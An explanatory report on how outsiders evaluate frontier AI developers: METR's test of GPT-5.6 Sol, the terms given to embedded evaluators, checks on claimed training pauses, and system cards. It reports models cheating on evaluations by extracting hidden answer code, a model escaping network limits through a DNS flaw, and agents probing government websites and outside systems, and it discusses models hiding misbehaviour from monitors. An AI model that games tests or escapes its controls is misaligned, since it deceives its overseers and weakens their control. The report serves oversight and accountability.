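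For 2026 models, evaluators have often said more about the version they tested than about how long they had to test it. METR's summary of its work on GPT-5.6 Sol identifies the versions precisely but doesn't give the number of days, so readers can't tell whether METR had three days or three weeks. They can confirm that an outside judgement existed before general release, because METR published the summary on 26 June, 13 days before OpenAI opened the model to the public.

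### What outside evaluators receive before release

Evaluators used to test models much as an ordinary customer would, but their access has improved. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (BrainAI Pro, 2025), a secondhand summary of OpenAI's account, reports that in 2025 the UK institute tested the protections against biological misuse in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent every week and had tools that the public didn't. OpenAI also has a voluntary agreement with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). For o3, the UK institute tested cyber, chemical and biological abilities, METR tested how well the model worked on its own, and Apollo Research tested whether it would deceive people strategically.

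METR (2026) had good access to GPT-5.6 Sol by these standards. OpenAI provided the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, and METR could read the model's raw chain of thought (its written step-by-step reasoning). OpenAI also answered a questionnaire on its main safety claims and told METR about incidents inside the company.

METR still couldn't measure how capable the model was. METR's measure is the "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, so METR had to decide how to score such attempts.

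If a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 40 hours, it might solve three honestly, fail two and cheat on five. Counting cheating as failure gives a success rate of 30% and a time horizon shorter than 40 hours, while counting it as success gives 80% and a horizon longer than 40 hours. Leaving out the five tasks it cheated on gives 60%, but the five remaining results are far too few to rely on.

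METR's actual results varied even more:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tests |

The upper end of the middle estimate, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the spread to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for a barefoot person and over 3,000 for the same person in boots. Each way of scoring is defensible. A model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task, but it may have been able to do it honestly, and breaking into a test is itself a skill. METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

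METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other test scores, shared by OpenAI, and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. The conclusion may well be right, but it depends partly on OpenAI's own evidence and on the assumption that progress hadn't suddenly sped up. Anyone who cites it as independent confirmation should mention this.

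METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* notes similar conditions for a test in 2025. METR said it understood the review to be about confidential information and had not changed any conclusions or softened its tone as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on private information, so METR asked readers not to treat its work as "robust formal oversight".

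Evaluators sometimes publish findings that a developer won't like. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of an Anthropic risk report and said the section did not adequately support its conclusion. One weakness was a survey of how people used the model, which METR considered too small and coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. METR had seen five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version and a draft of the company's internal review, and had received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR accepts no payment for this kind of work, according to its *Featured Research*, although companies supply the access and computing credit it needs.

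GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, which METR found somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If a later model appeared to behave much better, it might have improved or learned to hide its misbehaviour from the monitors. METR said that better access to the finished model couldn't settle which had happened, and that finding out would require deep access to a company's internal systems.

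### The promise of embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. The evaluators were to have access like an employee's. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic said evaluators could observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models.

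Evaluators who stay for months can read more of the evidence themselves than outside researchers could during that summer's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI, which had originally given them two, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The three had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose results were often wrong or overconfident, one of the three said.

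The companies began setting conditions almost immediately. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 22 September that OpenAI had published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work, including time for the company to fix problems before publication. The first assessor Anthropic named was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and Anthropic said it would pay for the work directly. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

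In October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they were worried about trade secrets. Anthropic then became more open in the negotiations, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams.

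On 16 November, OpenAI named four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. The table sets out the terms at both companies, according to the evaluators, the companies and news reports.

| Evaluator | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (six people) | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
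| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological risks in the August 2026 risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Whether models try to undermine their training or controls | Can speak freely only with approved staff; OpenAI can request redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one run; a broader test of monitoring awaits agreement |
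| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks from early December) | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models; no public results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The insides of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

### Did access fall short of the promise?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says that AI companies are right to admit evaluators but are not giving them the full employee-like access the companies promised. He made this case against OpenAI in detail in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, he praised the choice of partners but pointed out that the projects were short, that evaluators couldn't read the company's Slack messages, and that OpenAI limited whom they could talk to. He added that none of the four projects would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

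The evaluators' descriptions support him. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce had just negotiated those terms and hoped for a longer project in 2027, so it had little reason to make them sound worse than they were. OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's project was narrower than METR had proposed.

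Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), which carried the NPR story, says that if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report something OpenAI has hidden may not want it to know about the conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

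Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, said he had watched evaluators negotiate for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why evaluators had to negotiate when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. OpenAI reportedly said it fired the three for improperly sharing information during an outside safety project, and they may resent their dismissal. But Balesni was describing events he had seen, and the published terms are consistent with his account.

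OpenAI's replies mostly describe the access as valuable and don't claim that it matches an employee's. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, called it "deep access" to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. The company told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen these relationships. It also said evaluators can ask to speak with staff who aren't on the approved list. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's announcement connected the projects to the White House accord, which requires independent assessments but not employee-like access. Thezvi thinks OpenAI is plausibly meeting the accord, but the accord sets a lower standard than Altman did on 12 September.

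Mowshowitz is therefore right about OpenAI, at least for this first phase. His claim is weaker for Anthropic. METR has said that outsiders should ideally have access to code, including training code, and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee who studies similar questions. If Anthropic's description is accurate, METR's access there comes close. Employees on a risk team may not see customer data or legal advice either. The ban on information about model architecture is harder to judge because it could hide something relevant to a model's risks. METR did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, so the October report contains only Anthropic's side. Anthropic's other evaluators have much less freedom, and SecureBio can't publish without permission.

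Anthropic and OpenAI give their outside reviewers different publication rights. Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings and that METR may publicly dispute redactions. Transluce controls the text of its report on OpenAI but can't publish anything about models that only OpenAI uses. That normally includes models still in training, so the public won't see Transluce's findings about them. Only the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will receive the complete report.

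OpenAI did grant rights that will help outsiders see how much the restrictions mattered. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI approved or refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, and Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something an OpenAI employee told Apollo. If these reports show that OpenAI refused few requests, the shortfall will look less serious than it did in November.

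OpenAI and Transluce also plan a project of about eight weeks in early 2027 that would cover how test results influence decisions to release models. This would come closer to checking whether OpenAI follows its own rules, but the two haven't finalised the details. The companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Outsiders can check whether each company names an auditor by that date, but the reported milestones don't include a minimum level of access for the auditor.

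## Checking a claimed pause or delay in training

Outsiders have mostly had to rely on the companies' own accounts of the pauses and delays in 2026. OpenAI stopped parts of its training in August and again in September, and Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model. Embedded evaluators may eventually be able to confirm when a training run stopped or started.

News headlines described these events as "paused", "delays" and "on hold", which mean different things. Pausing a training run interrupts work in progress. Delaying a run postpones its start, so no work has to stop. Putting a release on hold may not affect training. In August 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* that the leading companies had settled on a milder word, "pacing", and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

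### What to ask

Six questions help make such a claim specific enough to check:

- Which training run or model does it cover?
- Which activities stopped, and which carried on?
- What date had the company planned before the change?
- What has to happen before work resumes?
- Who decided, and who can end the pause?
- What can somebody outside the company see?

Suppose a company with 100,000 chips says it has "paused frontier training for two weeks". The paused run was using 60,000 chips, and the company has moved 50,000 of them to smaller experiments. The statement is true, but only 10,000 chips are idle, and the research may hardly slow down.

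A delay is measured from the original date, so it matters what that date was and whether the company could have met it. A company that moves a training run from 1 November to 1 January can claim a delay of 61 days. But if the chips for the run wouldn't have arrived until 15 December, the safety work delayed it by only 17 days.

### OpenAI's August pause

Right after its models attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a limited way of running code "fairly quickly", OpenAI wrote on 18 August, and then examined the affected jobs one at a time.

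On 7 August OpenAI announced a pause in some work on Astra, its next flagship model, which it thought might have dangerous hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted a White House official as saying that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release. Such confirmation from outside a company is rare, but the official was repeating what OpenAI had said, and was referring to the model's release rather than its training.

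In its 18 August announcement, OpenAI also said that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its "largest planned frontier RL run" remained on hold. It described the two-week pause in the past tense, so the pause had presumably begun by 4 August and ended before the public heard of it.

Despite its broad title, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that only some training stopped. Smaller runs, other research and work on customer products continued. Some Astra training also continued where it met the new security rules, but a "significant number" of other Astra jobs had to wait until engineers moved them to safer systems. OpenAI did not claim to have paused pre-training.

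OpenAI called the largest run "planned", so it had not started. The company didn't give the run's original date or say when the hold began. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, dates the end of the hold to 28 August, so the hold lasted at least ten days after the announcement. Before proceeding, OpenAI wanted to study model behaviour in smaller runs, validate its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment". It didn't say how much evidence would be enough, so an outsider can't tell whether those ten days produced enough or OpenAI settled for less than it first wanted.

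OpenAI also didn't say who had made the decision, though its leadership normally makes such decisions under its *Preparedness Framework v2*. The framework already required safeguards during development for models at the Critical level. OpenAI formally applied that level to Astra on 1 September, so its August restrictions on Astra may have been an early application of the rule. If so, OpenAI deserves credit for keeping its promise, but this part of the pause doesn't show that it would do more than its rules require.

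OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave only one figure, for monitoring, which uses extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to run. Monitoring is an ongoing part of the new safeguards, so this figure doesn't measure the cost of the pause itself, which isn't public.

### The September stop

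According to the Chinese technology site ITHome, OpenAI disclosed in November that a research model in training had got round its network restrictions on 20 September and gained limited internet access by exploiting a configuration flaw in DNS, the system that translates web names into network addresses. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, a broader stop than the previous one. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists another OpenAI decision, on 28 September, to halt the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, but that concerned a release, not training.

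News accounts differ on what caused the September stop. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, attributed it to the incident of 20 September. The Associated Press connected it with incidents over the summer, in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI had disclosed the probing only hours before the stop became public, which may explain the connection. OpenAI's November account supports the Press Trust's version, though the company wrote it two months after the stop.

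The reason for the pause affects what OpenAI needed to fix. If the problem was one gap in the network, engineers could close it and restart. If OpenAI stopped because its agents had repeatedly gone where they weren't supposed to, it would also need evidence that the models' behaviour had changed. The company said only that it would resume when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

Even the dates are uncertain. OpenAI had announced the wider stop by 25 September. Work resumed around 1 October if the 11 days began on 20 September, or around 6 October if they began on the 25th.

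Future stops may leave better evidence. ITHome reports that OpenAI has built a "Control Room" that can cut off model output from research jobs within 35 seconds of an order to stop. It is built into the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each research job shutting itself down. If the system keeps a log, an outside evaluator could use it to check when each job stopped and restarted.

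The log would probably also contain many short pauses, because under the August rules staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. Counting the pauses would therefore reveal little about how cautious the company was.

### Anthropic's summer pause

On 19 August, Axios reported Anthropic's claim that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. If those weeks had already passed when Anthropic published the post, the pause was under way when Axios reported the claim.

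An environment is a simulated setting in which a model practises tasks, such as a computer network to break into. A company can remove the risky environments while the same model continues to practise mathematics or ordinary programming, so Anthropic's pause was probably narrower than OpenAI's. However, Anthropic decided which environments counted as higher-risk, and outsiders don't know what share of its training used them.

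Anthropic repeated the claim in the prospectus for its stock market listing, which it published on 26 October. Hindustan Times (2026) reports that the company suspended the tests after its models reached real computer systems outside their test environments. The same document also reported a delay to a much larger project.

### One delay or two?

In the prospectus, Anthropic said it had delayed pre-training a new frontier base model "for more than a month" to improve its protection against theft of its model weights. Hindustan Times described this as a pause in training, but the quoted wording describes a postponed start.

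Five weeks later, on 30 November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that Anthropic had moved pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to strengthen security around the weights and improve alignment. CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* quotes him as saying the delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents" or a credible concern about one.

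These two descriptions probably refer to the same delay. Both concern the start of pre-training for a new model, and both include weight security as a reason. "More than a month" is compatible with "at least six weeks". The technology blog Tech Trenches, which quotes the prospectus, treats them as the "same fact".

The strongest argument for two delays is the tense of the prospectus. If more than a month of delay had already passed by 26 October, the original start date must have been in September or earlier, which contradicts Amodei's November date. But Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic had "recently" chosen to delay the run, so that month might not have passed yet. 20 November is exactly six weeks before 1 January and more than three weeks after the prospectus became public.

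The essay adds a reason and gives a longer period, which could mean either that Anthropic extended the same delay after October or that Amodei described an unchanged decision more fully. Neither document names the model, so readers can't be certain until Anthropic clarifies. Until then, it would be a mistake to credit the company with two separate delays.

The October disclosure also helps answer a critic quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), who accused Anthropic of missing its schedule and then presenting the failure as moral restraint. If there was only one delay, Anthropic disclosed it and gave a security reason before November began, so it didn't invent the reason after missing the date. But the company could still have known in October that it would miss the date for other reasons.

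### What Anthropic changed, and what continued

The delay applies to one large run. Smaller research and development at Anthropic continues, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Mathur reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from its reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference teams, to work on security, alignment, monitoring and safeguards. It was moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. If an evaluator confirmed these transfers, the delay would be more credible, because people who prepare training runs would be doing other work. Knowing how many people remained on the original teams would also help.

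Amodei said Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Readers can't judge how much safer the weights have become without knowing how serious those issues were. Mathur described other work that relates more closely to the coming model. The company is improving its pre-training data, and it assesses whether important new algorithms are safe and easy to monitor before it uses them in training.

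Anthropic also announced two delays at later stages. It delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, CNA reported, and it has held back general releases. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei on the "costly delays" that resulted. According to Business Today, the hold applies only to some frontier models and lasts until the systems that detect and prevent misuse reach a higher standard.

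A hold on releases should be easier to observe than a delay in training, because customers notice new models. But Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to the public on 9 November, three weeks before the essay. The hold may have begun after that or may not have covered the model. Without a start date and a list of the models affected, a later launch won't necessarily prove that Anthropic broke its commitment.

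### The 14-day wait

Under its new rule, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Work on security, alignment and safety is exempt once Anthropic has cleared the model for internal use. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and says the company could lengthen the wait.

The delay is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build more capable models, which then help build the next ones. It gives people more time to examine each model before it influences its successor. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei compares the delay to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

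How much the rule slows progress depends on how much better the new model is at research, because staff can keep using the old one during the wait. Suppose the new model would let them work 1.25 times as fast. In a 14-day wait, staff using the old model do what would have taken 11.2 days with the new one, so they lose 2.8 days. If the new model would double their speed, they lose seven days. At the smaller speed-up, they would lose 18 days in a 90-day wait, the longest that Amodei wants Congress to require.

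METR found some evidence that the effect is already large. In November it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Tech Trenches reports that about 80% of the speed-up probably came from the company's own use of AI. Most of the gain came from AI assisting researchers. METR called the evidence from staff very hard to interpret. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers of the public report can't fully check the estimate.

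Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which work is capability research and which is exempt safety work. It also objects that Amodei didn't say anyone would check the 14 days or publish a log of the jobs that used the model. Amodei did write that an evaluator could judge which work counts as safety research.

The 14-day wait begins after training ends, but staff can use checkpoints while training continues. If researchers are allowed to use a nearly finished checkpoint for capability work, they could get much of the benefit before the wait begins.

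### Is the delay real, and did it cost anything?

Tech Trenches objects to the November announcement more broadly because outsiders never saw the original date and won't see pre-training start, and because Anthropic alone decides when its preparations are good enough. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept releasing products, with Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before the stock market listing. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told CNBC that the company had "called for pacing, not pausing".

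This argument is right about what outsiders can see, but the launches are weak evidence that the claim of a delay is false. Developers train models months before release, so a run postponed from November to January couldn't have affected products that came out in September or early November. If the delay is real, its effect on products should appear in 2027.

The share price doesn't settle the question either. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, says the shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay. Investors may have thought six weeks didn't matter, or welcomed the emphasis on safety. But the index company MSCI was also adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares regardless of the essay.

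The best evidence for the delay is the prospectus, because investors can sue a company over materially false statements in it. For this reason, Tech Trenches, though otherwise scornful, accepts that Anthropic moved something. Anthropic also had a reason to play down the delay, since it warned in the same document that training pauses could reduce revenue and leave it behind competitors.

However, the reported wording of the prospectus supports only a delay of more than a month for security reasons. The move from November to January comes from the essay. Investors can also sue over misleading public statements by the head of a listed company, but courts usually give companies more leeway on predictions, such as a plan for January. Listing the delay as a risk doesn't show that it was important, either, because companies list many risks to protect themselves, and Anthropic's list took up about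 94 pages.

Amodei argues that six weeks is a substantial sacrifice because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. Rivals did keep releasing models, with OpenAI releasing Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 in November, according to thezvi's *AI #196*, and Google releasing Gemini 4 Neon. But the sacrifice would be much smaller if Anthropic couldn't have started in November anyway, or if its smaller experiments make the January run more productive.

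Anthropic's most useful promise for the coming months is to extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security progress by January. An extension would be a greater sacrifice than the original delay and would show that the date wasn't fixed in advance. Starting on time would be ambiguous, since Anthropic hasn't published a standard that its preparations must meet. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer signs off on risk assessments before more powerful training runs, so the final check is also internal.

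Amodei makes a much larger conditional promise in the essay. He believes it is possible to build AI safely, but says that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi sees no explanation of why Amodei expects to discover such a mistake and then stop. The six-week delay is weak evidence that Anthropic would do so, because the company can postpone one run without giving up its plan to build more capable models.

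### What would settle the matter

To confirm Anthropic's delay, an outsider would need a training plan written before the decision that gives the original start date. They would also need evidence that the chips, data and software would have been ready by then. They could then check the computing cluster's logs to see when pre-training began. METR is well placed to look for these records because its staff reviewed Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and some now work inside the company. METR could confirm the old and new dates without revealing anything about the model's architecture.

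The notice that EU law requires for such a model could also help. If Anthropic sent it in the autumn, that would suggest the company already had firm plans for the run. But the notice is confidential, and the law doesn't require the developer to report every later change of schedule.

The public can make a rougher check after the model's release. GPT-4 reportedly took 90 to 100 days to pre-train. If Anthropic's run takes as long and starts in January, pre-training will end in April or later, with reinforcement learning and testing still to come. If Anthropic released a model built on that run in February, the January start date would be seriously in doubt. Readers could apply this test only if the system card identified the base model and gave the date its pre-training began. Dated perplexity scores for each new base model, like those in OpenAI's November proposal, would also help.

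For OpenAI, the most useful records would be the start and stop times of its largest jobs in August and September, the original date for the run it held until 28 August, and the evidence that persuaded it to proceed. METR's project at OpenAI covers the company's largest reinforcement learning run, but it isn't clear whether this is the run OpenAI held back.

| Claim | Evidence | Source of the evidence | Remaining doubt |
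|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused deployment-focused RL for two weeks | Announcement of 18 August | OpenAI | Exact dates; what the chips did meanwhile |
| OpenAI held its largest planned RL run until 28 August | Statement during the hold, and a later restart date | OpenAI | Original date; what evidence met the condition |
| OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its strongest models for 11 days in September | OpenAI's November post | OpenAI, through ITHome | Start and end dates; news accounts differ on the cause |
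| Anthropic paused higher-risk RL environments in the summer | August post and prospectus | Anthropic, partly through Hindustan Times | Which environments; how much training they covered |
| Anthropic delayed pre-training by more than a month | Prospectus, with legal liability for false statements | Anthropic, through Hindustan Times and Tech Trenches | Which model; probably the same delay as in the next row |
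| Anthropic moved pre-training from November to January | Amodei's essay | Anthropic, through CNA and Mathur | Whether it could have started in November; when it will start |
| Anthropic will extend the delay if progress falls short | Conditional promise in the essay | Anthropic, through CNA | No published standard; Anthropic is the judge |
| Anthropic moved staff to safety and security work | Approximate numbers and some team names | Anthropic, through Mathur | How many remain on capability work |
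| Anthropic waits 14 days before a new model helps build successors | Rule announced in the essay | Anthropic, through CNA and Mathur | Use of earlier checkpoints; who checks compliance |
| Anthropic is holding back general releases | Amodei's essay; launches are visible to customers | Anthropic, through Scripps News and Business Today | Which models; when the hold began |

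## Comparing the announcement with the system card

The comparison has to start from a written list of the announcement's claims, because few people remember its exact words by the time the developer publishes a system card.

### How to make the comparison

To compare the announcement with the system card, a reader can list every safety claim the company made before release, with its date and exact wording. The list should include interviews, executives' posts and standing promises as well as the announcement. The reader can then look for the passage in the card that covers each claim, and mark the claim as shown, asserted, changed or absent.

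A claim is *shown* if the card gives a test, its result and enough about the method for a reader to judge whether the claim follows. Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* sets a similar standard, under which an outside reader should be able to follow the steps from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. A claim is *asserted* if the card repeats it without such evidence, *changed* if the card replaces it with something narrower or different, and *absent* if the card doesn't address it. An absent claim may still be true, because the company may have run the test and not published the result.

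Suppose a company promises in March that independent experts will test its model's hacking ability before release. If the system card published in August names the experts, describes 100 practice networks and reports that the model broke into 41 of them, it shows that the company kept its promise. If the card says only that "external experts tested the model extensively", it asserts this without showing it. If the experts tested an earlier, weaker model, the promise has changed.

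The reader should also record when the company published the card and which checkpoint it tested. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports results for the final version of the model, but the outside testers had an early snapshot. Their findings may therefore not apply to the model xAI released.

The comparison should also record which tests were omitted. Some developers disclose this. For example, xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) states that xAI had not tested the model's radiological and nuclear capabilities. More often, the reader has to compare the card with the developer's safety framework to see which risks are missing.

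A test result also depends on which tools the model had, how much effort it could spend on a task, and whether the safeguards were on. Samadi argues in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* that the state of the safeguards changes what a company can responsibly claim from a result. If a model refuses to help with a weapon while its filters are on, the refusal is evidence about the product, but not about what someone who stole the weights could do. Samadi's main case is OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose persuasiveness tests gave results that varied by form of output. OpenAI gave them all one "medium" risk label, so a reader who copied only the label would have missed the differences.

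Finally, save a dated copy. Developers revise their cards, sometimes within days.

### The first Gemini models

At its developer conference in May 2023, Google (2023) said that its next foundation model, Gemini, was "still in training" and would be available in various sizes "once fine-tuned and rigorously tested for safety". Google therefore promised to test Gemini before releasing it, but didn't say which tests it would use, who would run them or what result would stop the release.

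Google introduced Gemini 1.0 on 6 December 2023 in three sizes, Nano, Pro and Ultra, and published a technical report on all three the same day. It put Pro into its chatbot immediately but held back Ultra, the largest, saying it was still completing safety checks and refining the model. Google released Ultra to the public on 8 February 2024.

The 64-day wait is evidence that Google did not release Ultra as soon as it had impressive results to publish. It also means the December report described a version that Google was still changing, so readers couldn't assume the results applied to the released product.

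In January 2024, between the two releases, Google DeepMind piloted a new set of tests for dangerous capabilities on the Gemini 1.0 models. The tests covered persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, and a model's ability to spread without human help and to reason about itself. The researchers found no strong dangerous capabilities but reported early warning signs. Tests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons were still in development.

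The May 2023 promise therefore holds up better for Ultra than for Pro, which people were already using during these tests. Google can say it tested both models before release, because it ran other safety checks. Whether it tested Pro "rigorously" depends on a standard Google never stated.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing card

On 25 March 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental available to anyone for free. It said the model beat competitors on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". Transformer reported that the word "safety" did not appear in the announcement, so there were no safety claims in it to check. But Google had already agreed at the White House in 2023 to publish reports on major new models, and it had signed the Seoul commitments in 2024.

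Google published no model card on release day. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had tested the model before release and that model cards were "forthcoming". The next day Google's head of product for Gemini gave TechCrunch a different answer, saying the company considered the model an "experimental" release, according to *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns to pause AI development.

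The card came out on 16 April, 22 days after the release. It was six pages long, and an AI governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

Google then changed the card several times. The first version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) promised regular reports on dangerous-capability tests, "including one coming soon". According to PauseAI, that version didn't mention outside testing. On 28 April Google added a reference to "third party external testers" but did not identify them. By 9 May Google had dropped the promise of a report "coming soon" from the card's introduction and said that it might update its cards from time to time, though the deletion doesn't prove that it abandoned its plan. PauseAI acknowledges that Google published further technical reports by June, but says that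 none named the testers or stated whether governments had taken part.

Google DeepMind's public list, *Model cards*, currently gives 27 June 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but that is the date of an update. A reader who took it for the original publication date would calculate a delay of 94 days. Archived copies give a fairer figure of 22 days.

In August 2025 a group of British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of a "breach of trust" over the delay. Google and the other Seoul signatories had promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks, and to disclose whether outsiders such as government institutes had taken part in testing (Fortune, 2025). Google had already told Kahn and Nolan in April that the charge of broken promises was "inaccurate".

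Google has a reasonable defence on the timing of publication. One Seoul commitment requires companies to assess a model's risks before deploying it, and Google said it had done so. The wording PauseAI quotes sets no deadline for publishing the assessment, and PauseAI claims only that Google violated the "spirit" of the commitment.

The critics have a stronger case on outside testing. Another commitment requires companies to explain how, "if at all", external actors such as governments take part in assessing risks. According to PauseAI, Google didn't answer when Fortune asked about the UK AI Security Institute. Google later said that external testers had been involved, but didn't name them. If government testers had played no part, Google could have met this commitment by saying so.

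### "Experimental" and "not a frontier model"

Google's "experimental" label is a weak reason for having no card. Neither the White House commitments nor the Seoul commitments exempt experimental releases. The label didn't limit who could misuse the model, since anyone could use it for free. Google published the card on the same day it offered the model as a "Preview", and PauseAI describes the two versions as essentially the same. If the Preview needed a card, the public had just as much reason to want one for the experimental version three weeks earlier.

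Google's revisions show that a company can publish a card for an unfinished model early and correct it when it goes out of date. A company could also use the "experimental" label to avoid ever publishing a card. Google DeepMind lists no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro and explains in a footnote that it released the model "as an experimental model only".

OpenAI gave a better reason for releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card in April 2025. Kahn and Nolan reported that the company said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. OpenAI had promised to publish its findings with each *frontier* release, and the White House commitments covered only models more powerful than the best then available. OpenAI already offered stronger reasoning models, so the missing card probably didn't break either promise.

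The problem is that OpenAI decides which of its models count as frontier models. A model that is weaker than its rivals overall can also be better than its predecessors at something dangerous, such as finding flaws in software. One way to test the label is to compare it with the company's marketing. For example, Google could not credibly have called Gemini 2.5 Pro "not a frontier model" while advertising the model's lead over competitors.

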